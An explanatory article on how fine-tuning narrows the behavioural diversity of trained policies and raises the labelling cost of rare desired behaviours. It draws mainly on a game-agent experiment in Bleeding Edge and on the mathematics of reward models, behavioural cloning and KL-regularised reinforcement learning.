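# Behavioural diversity loss in fine-tuned policies and the labelling cost of rare desired behaviours

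## What is behavioural diversity, and why does labelling depend on it?

In machine learning, a policy is a trained model that chooses actions or writes text. It may behave differently on two runs from the same starting point, so it defines a probability distribution over everything it might do. A trajectory is one complete run, such as a game episode or a written answer. Behavioural diversity is how widely a policy's trajectories spread across different kinds of behaviour and different ways of carrying out each kind.

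Developers usually start with a policy that has imitated a large amount of human behaviour, then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples or on a reward. Fine-tuning usually makes the policy succeed more often, but with less varied behaviour. If a desired behaviour becomes rare, people have to review many more trajectories to label enough examples of it, and a model trained on their labels may not learn what they intended.

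### The training pipeline

The modern form of the procedure comes from work on language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a reward learned from human choices. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the full sequence of steps to an agent in a console video game.

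Training starts with broad imitation. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and a game agent learns to predict a human player's next controller action from what is on the screen. The resulting model, called the base policy, picks up the habits of novices and vandals as well as good players.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the same training objective, but developers replace the large mixed collection with a small set of chosen trajectories, such as good answers to instructions or successful runs of a task. The fine-tuned policy then produces new trajectories, several from each prompt or starting position, and people compare them. A comparison is a label recording which of two trajectories the labeller prefers.

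Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to compare continuations rather than score them, because their early experiments showed that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. They showed labellers four continuations at a time, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The judgements were still hard, and the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% for random guessing.

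The comparisons train a reward model, which gives any trajectory a single score. Developers often build it from the policy, replacing the part that picks the next action with one that outputs a number, so that it keeps what the policy has learned about the domain. The reward model scores episodes in place of human labellers, who could not score them all. Ziegler and colleagues used between 5,000 and 60,000 human labels for their main results, while the reinforcement learning that followed ran for two million episodes. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore describes reward models as proxy objectives.

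In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy generates trajectories, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring trajectories more probable. Most versions add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the adjusted reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy in training and ρ the reference policy. If π has come to give an answer ten times the probability that ρ gave it, the charge is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. A larger β therefore holds the policy closer to where it began.

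As the policy changes, its trajectories become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score trajectories unlike those in its training data. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues addressed this by continuing to sample from the current policy, collect new labels and retrain the reward model. Drawing trajectories for labelling from the current policy is called on-policy sampling.

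### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Jelley and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Here the gap between two trajectories' scores predicts how often a labeller prefers one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

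Training adjusts the scores to make the labels that people actually gave as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big)$$

If the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the gap of 1.5 means it predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.82. If the labeller prefers A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the labeller prefers B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's by much larger amounts.

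The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. A trajectory's score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other trajectories, and the comparisons link those scores to each other.

### Behaviour types, and two other kinds of variety

A behaviour type is a class of trajectories that a person would count as doing the same thing, such as reaching the left exit of a room. The boundaries between types depend on what the person wants to tell apart. In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) defined the types explicitly for a set of simulated robot tasks. Pushing two blocks into two target zones has four types, and steering past six obstacles to a finish line has 24. They recorded roughly equal numbers of human demonstrations of each type, so a policy that imitates them faithfully should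 show every type about equally often.

An invented example shows how a policy can improve while a type nearly disappears. An agent has to leave a room by any of three exits:

| Outcome | Base policy | Fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left exit | 25% | 44% |
| Middle exit | 25% | 45% |
| Right exit | 10% | 1% |
| No exit reached | 40% | 10% |
| **Success (any exit)** | **60%** | **90%** |

The policy now has a much higher success rate, and it is much better for most purposes. But a designer who wants an agent that leaves by the right exit has lost nine in ten examples of that behaviour.

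The same loss can happen within a single behaviour type. The right exit might still account for 10% of all runs, but with every one of those runs starting on the left side of the room. A subgroup is a behaviour type combined with a starting condition, such as reaching the right exit from a right-hand start. A subgroup can almost disappear while the overall frequency of its type looks normal, as happened with Jelley and colleagues' game agent.

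Variety in types of behaviour is different from variety in wording or motion, though people often confuse the two. A language model can phrase one idea in twenty ways. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both kinds in Olmo 3, an openly released family of language models. Stories that one fine-tuned version wrote to the same prompt were more varied in wording but more alike in meaning than the base policy's. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

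In robotics, the counterpart is variety of motion. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured variety in the shape of a robot arm's path, after removing differences due only to the target's position. More of this variety in the demonstrations improved imitation up to a point, then worsened it once the robot could no longer settle on a strategy.

Variety among behaviour types is distinct from variety among the routes within one type. If "solves the problem correctly" is the behaviour type, then an algebraic solution and a geometric one are two routes within it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct mathematical solutions used the same approach, and checked two standard measures against their answers, one based on shared word pairs and one on similarity of meaning. On both measures, light rewording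 could make two solutions with the same approach score as more different than two solutions with different approaches. Behavioural diversity here covers types and the routes within them, but not differences in wording alone.

### How to measure it, and what each measure misses

The simplest measure of behavioural diversity is a table showing the share of trajectories that belong to each type of behaviour. It shows which types have disappeared, but someone must define the types beforehand and assign every trajectory to one, and the table doesn't distinguish routes within a type unless they are listed separately. Small samples can also miss rare behaviours. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), a study of robot policies, ran each policy 32 times from each saved starting scene and cautions that seeing only one behaviour does not rule out rare alternatives. A type with a true share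 of 1% would be missed in all 32 runs about 72% of the time.

Entropy compresses the table into one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where each *p* is the share of one type. It is zero when the policy always does the same thing and highest when all types are equally common. Jia and colleagues scale it to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, counting successful runs only, the invented agent falls from 0.94 to 0.68.

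Entropy doesn't show which type's share shrank, since swapping the shares of the left and right exits leaves it unchanged. Using it as the measure also makes an even spread the ideal. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) objects that human demonstrations need not be evenly spread, and instead measures how far a policy's shares differ from the human ones.

Entropy over behaviour types can also hide how behaviour depends on the starting state. If a robot always goes left from left-hand starts and right from right-hand starts, and the starts are evenly split, its entropy over the two types is maximal even though it has only one behaviour from any given start. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy separately for each starting state and average the results, which gives this robot a zero. That average can still hide a collapse at one start among many, so when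 the subgroup matters, the only reliable check is to measure its share directly.

The effective number of modes is the exponential of entropy, an idea from ecology. A population with an effective number of three is as diverse as one with three equally common species. The invented agent goes from 2.80 effective exits to 2.11, which is easier to interpret than a fall in entropy. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) extended the idea to samples that nobody has sorted into types. Their method puts the pairwise similarities of *n* samples in a matrix, divides it by *n*, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score ranges from 1, when all samples are identical, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

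The score depends on the similarity function, which the user supplies. If that function responds to phrasing, the score will count different phrasings as diversity. The score also gives little weight to behaviours that are already rare. Friedman and Dieng show that, when types are wholly dissimilar, the score is the effective number of types multiplied by the geometric mean of the diversity within each type, weighted by the types' shares. If each exit in the example had two equally used and quite different routes, the fine-tuned agent would score 4.22. Removing one of the two routes to the right exit would lower the score only to 4.19, even though it would eliminate half the ways of producing the desired behaviour.

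*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that are more sensitive to rare classes. The most extreme is a plain count of the types present. If the right exit fell from 1% to nothing, that count would drop from three to two, while the usual effective number would drop only from 2.11 to 2.00. But the count would not have changed during the earlier fall from 10% to 1%.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often compare a policy's success rate in one attempt (pass@1) with its success rate in *k* attempts (pass@k), where a problem counts as solved if at least one of the *k* attempts is right. The comparison distinguishes how reliably a policy solves problems from whether it can solve them at all. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base policy got 56% of single attempts right and a fine-tuned one got 93%, but with sixteen attempts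 per problem, all the models solved 94% to 97% of the problems.

Neither pass@1 nor pass@32 measures how many different ways a policy succeeds, so both can rise while diversity falls. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised pass@1 from 15% to 28% and pass@32 from 60% to 64%. Over the same training, the average number of distinct approaches among sixteen correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

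### What labellers get to see

In the standard pipeline, people compare trajectories generated by the policy. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is often not correct or even good, only better than the alternative shown. If two runs both end at the left exit, a labeller can say which was quicker or smoother but cannot record that the right exit would have been better.

In the invented table, two trajectories drawn at random from the base policy have a 19% chance of including at least one that takes the right exit. With the fine-tuned policy the chance is 2%, although each pair takes about as long to watch. Jelley and colleagues also note that gathering enough labelled examples of the desired behaviour takes much more human time when agents have little diversity.

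Fine-tuning can also make labelling easier. Someone who wants the left exit now sees it in 44% of runs instead of 25%, and has fewer failures to watch. How hard labelling is therefore depends on the rate of the desired behaviour, *p*, meaning its share of the trajectories the policy produces, and the overall success rate is a poor guide to it. If a sample contains no run through the right exit, no comparison within that sample can favour one, however carefully people label it.

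## What did the game-agent experiment find?

The room with three exits simplifies a real experiment, in which Jelley and colleagues trained an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a 2020 console game, and then tried to make it leave its starting area by one particular exit. Fine-tuning made the agent better at reaching every exit, but the agent almost never went from the right-hand starting points to the right-hand exit. The researchers base their claim that low diversity makes labelling expensive on a separate comparison, which examines the effect of skipping pre-training.

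### The task and the base policy

In *Bleeding Edge*, two teams of four fight over a map of islands, and each team starts on a small launch island. A player appears at one of four nearby spawn points, two on the left and two on the right, and crosses the island to one of three jumppads, ramps that throw the player to the main island. The jumppads land players in different places, so people choose one based on where their opponents are. Crossing the launch island efficiently takes about ten seconds.

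This part of the game suited the study because people show all three behaviours in it and a program can easily record which one occurred. A designer might want an agent that always takes the left jumppad, whereas a policy that imitates people will take it only some of the time. Reinforcement learning from scratch was not a realistic alternative because an agent pressing buttons at random never reached a jumppad, so it would have had no successes to learn from.

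The agent played from the screen image, which it received ten times a second, and was given no coordinates. It responded with settings for twelve buttons and two joysticks. The policy was a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, with 103 million parameters and a memory of about three seconds of play. The researchers trained it to imitate 71,940 recordings of individual players, totalling 9,875 hours, or more than a year of continuous play.

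They then ran this base policy for 1,000 episodes, always with the same character and from a random spawn point. It reached a jumppad in 56% of episodes, with a bias towards the middle one, as in human play. They suspect that many of the failures came from differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings show thirteen characters in various costumes and give the policy some earlier play as context, whereas each test episode began with an empty memory.

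### What fine-tuning changed

For fine-tuning, Jelley and colleagues selected 300 successful runs from the same recordings, 100 for each jumppad. All featured the test character and ended when the player reached the jumppad. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on four graphics processors, while training the base policy took about four days on eight.

The fine-tuned policy reached a jumppad in 89% of runs. It also divided its runs more evenly among the three jumppads, in line with the balanced examples, so its outcomes were more diverse than before fine-tuning. On the project's website, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues describe the shares as roughly even.

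Fine-tuning also made runs to the left jumppad and runs to the right jumppad each more common. After fine-tuning, more than 30% of all runs went to the left jumppad. Under the base policy, the left and middle jumppads together accounted for at most 56% of runs, so the left jumppad's share was at most 28% if the middle one was more popular. The researchers report that the rate for the right jumppad also rose. Examples of either outcome would therefore have been faster to find after fine-tuning.

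Fine-tuning reduced the variety of routes the agent took. Heatmaps of 1,000 runs at each stage show varied and sometimes roundabout paths for the base policy, and more direct ones for the fine-tuned policy. Losing some of this variety did no harm, since it included long detours and runs that never reached their destination. But some useful routes nearly disappeared too, and the researchers traced the problem only after a later stage of training had gone badly.

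### Why the left worked and the right did not

To teach the agent a preference, the researchers recorded 2,400 new runs of the fine-tuned policy, 1,000 for training a reward model and 1,400 for testing it. They didn't raise the sampling temperature, which would have made the policy's choices more random, because they judged the behaviour diverse enough already.

The researchers compared runs using a rule instead of human labellers. A run to the preferred jumppad beat a run to another jumppad, which beat a run that reached none, and within each group the shorter run won. This let them study the effect of the number of comparisons without the noise of human judgement, and compare every run with every other. A thousand runs make 1000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, which accounts for the study's largest setting of 500,000 comparisons. About fifteen runs are enough for 100 comparisons. The paper's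 remarks about human time are estimates, since the study did not measure any labelling.

The reward model gave each episode a score between 0 and 1. Jelley and colleagues then trained the agent with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that reinforces an episode's actions in proportion to its score. They ran 9,600 episodes in batches of 16, which gave 600 updates in about a day of play. They trained only the final layers of the network. They also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because the rest of the network was fixed.

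When the left jumppad was the target, the agent learned to take it consistently with every reward model tested, including those trained on only 100 comparisons, but it needed most of the 600 updates to do so.

After a day of training, the agents took the right jumppad in only about 40% of runs, even though the task looked like a mirror image of the left-hand one. Longer training might have raised that figure, since the left-hand case had used up most of the same budget.

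The fine-tuned policy's successful runs to the left jumppad started fairly evenly from all four spawn points. Of its successful runs to the right jumppad, 84% started from the bottom-left spawn point and only 1% from the two right-hand spawn points combined.

Those percentages imply that roughly two or three in every 1,000 runs showed the missing behaviour, going from a right-hand spawn to the right jumppad. That is about one in 200 of the runs that started on that side. Each spawn point starts about 250 of every 1,000 runs. Since one spawn supplied 84% of the runs to the right jumppad, at most about 300 runs went there, and probably nearer 200, because some runs from that spawn went to the left jumppad. Only 1% of those 200 to 300 runs came from a right-hand spawn.

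Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces. Half of the 9,600 training episodes began on the right. At the initial rate, only about 24 of those 4,800 episodes would have reached the right jumppad over the whole day, or one every 25 updates. The labelling rule also ranked reaching a wrong jumppad above reaching none, so training from those spawns would mostly have favoured the other two jumppads. A policy that always took the right jumppad from the left-hand spawns and never from the right-hand ones would succeed in 50% of runs, so a result near 40% fits this explanation.

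Other results from the study support this explanation. The reward models built on the policy were about as accurate for the right jumppad as for the left, so they are unlikely to have caused the difference. When the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to the base policy, it learned the two sides more equally, though more slowly and less well.

Whether fine-tuning created the imbalance is less certain. The paper plots the base policy's wider range of routes but gives no count by spawn point to compare with the 1%. The researchers balanced the 300 examples by jumppad but don't mention balancing them by spawn point. If most of the 100 runs to the right jumppad happened to start on the left, the policy may have learned that pattern from its examples. The 1% also describes a single fine-tuned policy, and another trained on a different 300 runs might have lost a different combination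 or none.

### How preference fine-tuning repaired the right-hand case

To remedy this, Jelley and colleagues added a stage between training the reward model and reinforcement learning, which they call preference fine-tuning. The reward model scored the runs in its own training set, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate the top 20%, much as they had earlier trained it to imitate selected human runs. Reinforcement learning then started from the resulting policy.

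The top 20% of 1,000 runs is 200 examples, but it is only three of the roughly fifteen runs used for 100 comparisons. The extra stage reuses runs that already have labels, so it needs no further human time, and it took less than an hour of computing. The researchers compare it to a single round of Reinforced Self-Training, a language-model method that can repeat the cycle several times.

The extra preference fine-tuning stage improved the results for the left jumppad with every reward model. Training for the right jumppad had failed without this stage. With it, the agent learned to take the right jumppad almost every time, using the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons and the same day of reinforcement learning. Preference fine-tuning alone only partly shifted the agent toward either jumppad, so reinforcement learning was still necessary.

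According to the researchers, the extra stage makes the policy produce more of the behaviour that earns reward, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the agent learned to go right from the right-hand spawns. The imitated runs came from the same fine-tuned policy, so by the estimate above, only two or three of the 1,000 went from a right-hand spawn to the right jumppad. The agent must have learned to go right from those spawns mainly by imitating runs that began on the left.

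That could well happen here, because the extra stage changed only the last layers of the network, which turn its representation of the scene into actions. A stronger tendency to head for the right jumppad could carry over from one spawn point to another nearby. The paper gives no count by spawn point after this stage, so it does not show whether the right-hand spawns had already improved before reinforcement learning began. If the starting conditions had been less alike, imitating the highest-scoring fifth of the runs might have reproduced the imbalance instead of correcting it.

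Preference fine-tuning narrows the policy further, this time on purpose. In a workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues write that the agent becomes more specialised and less diverse at every stage of training, which generally makes learning more efficient but can make policies more brittle. In the first round of fine-tuning, the agent's routes did become less diverse, but its choice of jumppad became more even.

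### The comparison behind the labelling claim

Jelley and colleagues also tested whether pre-training on a year of general play helped. They trained the same network from scratch on the 300 selected runs until its loss appeared to settle, then ran it for 1,000 episodes. About 20% of its runs failed to reach any jumppad. Fewer than 10% reached the left one, even though a third of its training examples went there. The researchers call this narrow distribution surprising, given the balanced data.

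| | Base policy | Fine-tuned policy | Policy trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 9,875 hours of play | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on the 300 selected runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reached any jumppad | 56% | 89% | About 80% |
| Reached the left jumppad | At most 28% | Over 30% | Under 10% |

The labelling claim comes from the last two columns. At the rates in the table, a labeller would have to watch, on average, more than ten runs from that policy to find one that goes to the left jumppad, compared with about three from the fine-tuned policy.

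Both of those policies learned from the same 300 runs, but only one was pre-trained. The comparison therefore shows that skipping pre-training made runs to the left jumppad rarer, and so more expensive to label. The first two columns show that fine-tuning a pre-trained policy instead made runs to the left jumppad more common, along with runs to the right one, and the paper says that fine-tuning enables more efficient labelling. The labelling cost rose only for someone who needed a particular combination, such as a right-hand start and the right jumppad.

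Pre-training also gave the agent ways to recover from mistakes. After missing a jumppad and hitting the wall behind it, the pre-trained and fine-tuned agent could turn around and try again, while agents trained from scratch kept running into the wall. None of the 300 selected runs contains that mistake, so the recovery must have come from the general recordings. The researchers present this as an anecdote and did not count how often it happened, but it suggests that fine-tuning had not erased everything the agent had learned beyond the fine-tuning examples.

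The researchers also trained reward models for the policies trained from scratch and applied the same reinforcement learning. They predicted that a shortage of labels would harm a less diverse policy more, because a small set of comparisons would contain too few examples of the desired behaviour. But they tested these policies only with 500,000 comparisons, where a shortage of labels matters least. The study therefore contains no evidence on how the policies would compare with a realistic labelling budget.

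In the test they did run, the pre-trained and fine-tuned policy had the narrower spread over jumppads but still learned to take the left jumppad significantly better than the policy trained from scratch. It learned to take the right jumppad worse, which the researchers attribute to the routes it lacked. They caution that the results varied a lot because the policies trained from scratch had learned from so few examples.

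Smaller versions of the network, with 4 million and 25 million parameters, were also trained from scratch on the 300 runs. They failed to reach a jumppad much more often than the 103-million-parameter version. The 25-million version was biased towards the right jumppad, which made it harder to tell how size affected the later reinforcement learning. All three sizes learned from the same balanced examples, so the bias is further evidence that a balanced dataset does not guarantee a balanced policy.

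### Later and related work

In December 2025 Jelley and colleagues revised the paper and added Amos Storkey as an author. It is now a position paper arguing that developers should train agents the way they train language models, with the game experiment as a proof of concept.

Members of the same team also tried a different way of getting an agent to follow a chosen route. In *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game*, Bignell, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used the same 71,940 recordings to train agents that receive part of a recorded route along with their own recent play, and predict the action that will keep them on that route. The researchers tested the agents on eight routes not seen in training, including one to each jumppad, with ten attempts per route.

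The full model averaged 0.86 on a measure of how closely the agent's path matched the recording, while a plain imitation policy averaged 0.64. The plain policy did well only on the route to the middle jumppad, which just requires moving forward. The comparison favours the full model, because the plain policy had no way of knowing which route to follow. Still, the result suggests that someone who already has a recording of a rare behaviour can give it to the agent as a guide, instead of waiting for the behaviour to turn up by chance.

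Some narrowing may also happen before any fine-tuning. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of *Bleeding Edge*, compared the playing styles of people and a 222-million-parameter policy trained purely to imitate about 7,900 hours of human play. People differed in how readily they fought or fled and in how much they explored, while the policy's runs were much more uniform. The policy also played mostly alone, whereas people often cooperated or competed with others.

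Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. The human results on fighting and fleeing describe 123 people, each averaged over several games, whereas the policy's results come from one-minute runs of a single model. Even so, a policy that perfectly imitated a varied population should vary too. A base policy may be more diverse than the policies fine-tuned from it but still less diverse than the people it imitates.

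*ExToken* (2026) later examined how the variety of runs affects reinforcement learning outside the game, in robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Training on 512 ordinary runs per update did much worse than training on 1,024. But when the researchers generated 1,024 runs, discarded the half that were most alike and trained on the other 512, the policy did as well as with all 1,024. This method reduces the number of runs used for training, but not the number that must be generated. It also cannot recover a behaviour that is absent from all 1,024.

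*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) rewards groups of runs for succeeding and for differing in features the user specifies. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this produced more varied successful strategies while keeping performance competitive. The resulting agents were also better able to comply with user constraints and cope with disruptions, without further training. The method depends on the user choosing the right features. In *Bleeding Edge*, the user would have had to ask for every jumppad from every spawn point. Asking only for variety in the choice of jumppad would not have been enough, because the fine-tuned agent already had it.

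## Why does fine-tuning narrow behaviour, and can the training objective prevent it?

Jelley and colleagues fine-tuned their game agent on equal numbers of runs to each jumppad, yet it almost never went from the right-hand spawn points to the right jumppad. Imitation tends to lose behaviours that are too rare in the examples or that the model cannot represent. Reinforcement learning can also remove behaviours that the policy already has, even when they earn as much reward as the ones it keeps.

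### Why imitation loses behaviours

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy to make the chosen trajectories as probable as possible. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, set out the standard result that this amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence from the data to the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y) \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

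The divergence is zero only when the policy matches the data exactly, and it is infinite if the policy gives no probability to something the data contain. If a third of the examples take the right exit, the policy that minimises the divergence takes it a third of the time. So in principle, an imitating policy should be as varied as its examples.

But the examples are only a sample of what people do. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies behavioural cloning, the robotics term for imitating recorded actions. In the simplest case, where there are only a few possible states and actions, the probability that the cloned policy takes an action in a given state is the fraction of recorded visits to that state in which the demonstrator took it. An action that never appears therefore gets a probability of zero. If a person takes an action 10% of the time, there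 is a 35% chance that it never appears in ten recorded visits.

Reinforcement learning cannot then recover the missing action, because the policy never tries it and so gathers no information about it, however long it practises. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that on some tasks, when the dataset is too small, at least half of all possible datasets produce a cloned policy with this defect.

The number of examples for each starting condition therefore matters most, and fine-tuning sets are small by design. Even if the game agent's 100 runs to the right jumppad had been evenly spread, each spawn point would have had only 25. A neural network works better with few examples than a table of counts does, because it generalises between similar states and rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero. But a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand will still rarely be seen.

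A policy will also be narrow if it faithfully imitates examples that were too alike to begin with. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) estimated how many distinct ways of acting a dataset shows in similar situations. The average was between 1.0 and 1.2 for five widely used collections of simulated robot demonstrations, even though researchers had used such collections to test policies designed to capture several ways of acting. Developers may create the same uniformity by selecting only successful and efficient runs.

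Errors that build up over a run make matters worse. Once a cloned policy drifts into a state that the recordings don't cover, it has nothing to imitate. For runs of *H* steps, *S* states and *T* demonstrations, the expected loss of reward relative to the demonstrator is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^2 S \log T}{T}$$

and no method that sees only the demonstrations can do much better in the worst case. Doubling the length of the run quadruples this bound.

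Fine-tuning can reduce some behaviours more than others. Suppose a policy stays on course with probability 99.9% at each step of a common route, but only 99% on a rare route for which it had fewer examples. Over 100 steps, it completes 90% of its attempts at the common route and 37% at the rare one. The rare route's share of successful runs falls by more than half, even if the policy attempts it as often as people did.

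### Models that average, and models that smooth

Some policies cannot represent several behaviours. A policy that outputs a single action and minimises squared error learns the average of the actions it has seen. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the policy learns to steer straight into it.

Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes, and the averaging policy failed every run on all four. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that had learned two ways of grasping tissue. Averaging remained competitive on the simulated benchmarks with nearly uniform data, so those benchmarks would not have exposed the problem.

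Two kinds of model avoid averaging, but each can still lose behaviours. The first gives the policy a hidden random variable that determines which route to take. To tell 16 equally common routes apart, this variable must carry four bits of information. Training usually penalises the information it carries, and Datres and colleagues prove that the amount retained has an upper limit inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty. They conclude that the default penalty strength in ACT, a popular robot-imitation method, is likely to produce policies with only one way of acting.

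The other kind, which includes diffusion models, turns random noise into actions through a learned function. If the function is smooth, similar noise produces similar actions, so it cannot give much probability to many well-separated routes. Techniques that stabilise training by enforcing smoothness can therefore also remove behaviours. To cover such routes, the function has to change abruptly between them or produce invalid actions in the gaps. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the generative policies covered nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs.

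Language models don't have the averaging problem, because they assign a separate probability to every possible next token. Their narrowing during supervised fine-tuning must have other causes, such as the choice of examples.

A policy's success rate may not show that its behaviour has narrowed. On the tissue-grasping task, one policy collapsed to a single way of grasping during training and still succeeded 85% of the time.

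### Widening the policy where examples are scarce

Adding random actions to the cloned policy lets it occasionally try everything, but also harms performance in states where the demonstrations already show clearly what to do. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that, to keep the performance guarantee of ordinary cloning, the noise must shrink as the dataset grows. Finding a missing action can then take a very large number of runs.

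Their alternative, posterior behavioural cloning, adds variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt. It starts from the assumption that the demonstrator might have done anything, updates that assumption with the recordings, and averages over the possibilities that remain. In the simple case with counts, this amounts to adding one imaginary example of each action:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a) + 1}{T(s) + A}$$

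where *T(s,a)* is the number of times the demonstrator took action *a* in state *s*, *T(s)* is the number of visits to *s*, and *A* is the number of possible actions. If there are three actions and the demonstrator took the first on all ten visits, ordinary cloning gives the other two a probability of zero. The formula gives them 8% each. After a thousand such visits, it gives them only 0.1% each.

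The final policy mixes a small amount of this distribution into the ordinary cloned policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's performance guarantee is of the same order as the cloned policy's. To produce actions that the demonstrator takes only occasionally, the mixture needs roughly *A* + *H* times as many samples as the demonstrator, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this multiple barely depends on dataset size. When runs are short relative to the number of actions, no method with the same performance guarantee could do much better.

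Robot actions are continuous, so the practical version trains a group of models on resampled copies of the data instead of counting. It adds more noise to the recorded actions where the models' predictions disagree, then trains a standard policy on the noisy data.

The researchers tested this on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. Before practice, ordinary cloning succeeded in 22% of runs and the posterior version in 24%. They then let each policy practise for 2,000 runs and trained a second model on the results to choose the best of several actions the policy proposed. Success rose to 36% with ordinary cloning and 63% with the posterior version. Cloning with the same amount of noise everywhere reached 48%.

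On a real robot arm, given ten demonstrations and 100 practice runs, the posterior version put a piece of corn in a pot in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 of 20 for ordinary cloning.

In a further test on one simulated lifting task, using the wider policy only to propose actions at test time raised success from 68% to 83%, while using it only to collect the practice data lowered success to 29%. The gain on that task came from having more actions to choose from rather than from more varied experience.

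These results measure success rates, not the number of behaviour types. A wider spread of actions around a bowl helps a robot grasp it, but may not make the robot more likely to choose a different task strategy. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the method would help language models. Still, the method targets situations where a few examples have to represent a whole starting condition, and the game agent may have lost its right-hand runs in such a situation.

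### The end point that a KL penalty defines

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where *r*, ρ and β are the reward, the reference policy and the penalty strength, as before. The prompt or starting position is fixed, so the notation leaves it out.

It is possible to work out exactly which policy is best. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that begins by defining a candidate:

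$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* simply makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this for the reward in *J* makes the reference policy cancel out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

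The last sum is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. Therefore, π\* is the unique best policy. It multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of reward divided by β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to ask whether the best policy is a diverse one. Mode collapse is the concentration of a policy on one or a few of the good behaviours available to it. Dividing the formula for one trajectory by the formula for another removes *Z*:

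$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

When β is small, a small difference in reward greatly changes the odds of one behaviour over another. With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. A policy that reached this optimum would almost always produce its highest-scoring behaviour.

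When two behaviours have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference policy. If one was a hundred times rarer than the other, it remains a hundred times rarer whatever the value of β, so loosening the penalty doesn't change the ratio.

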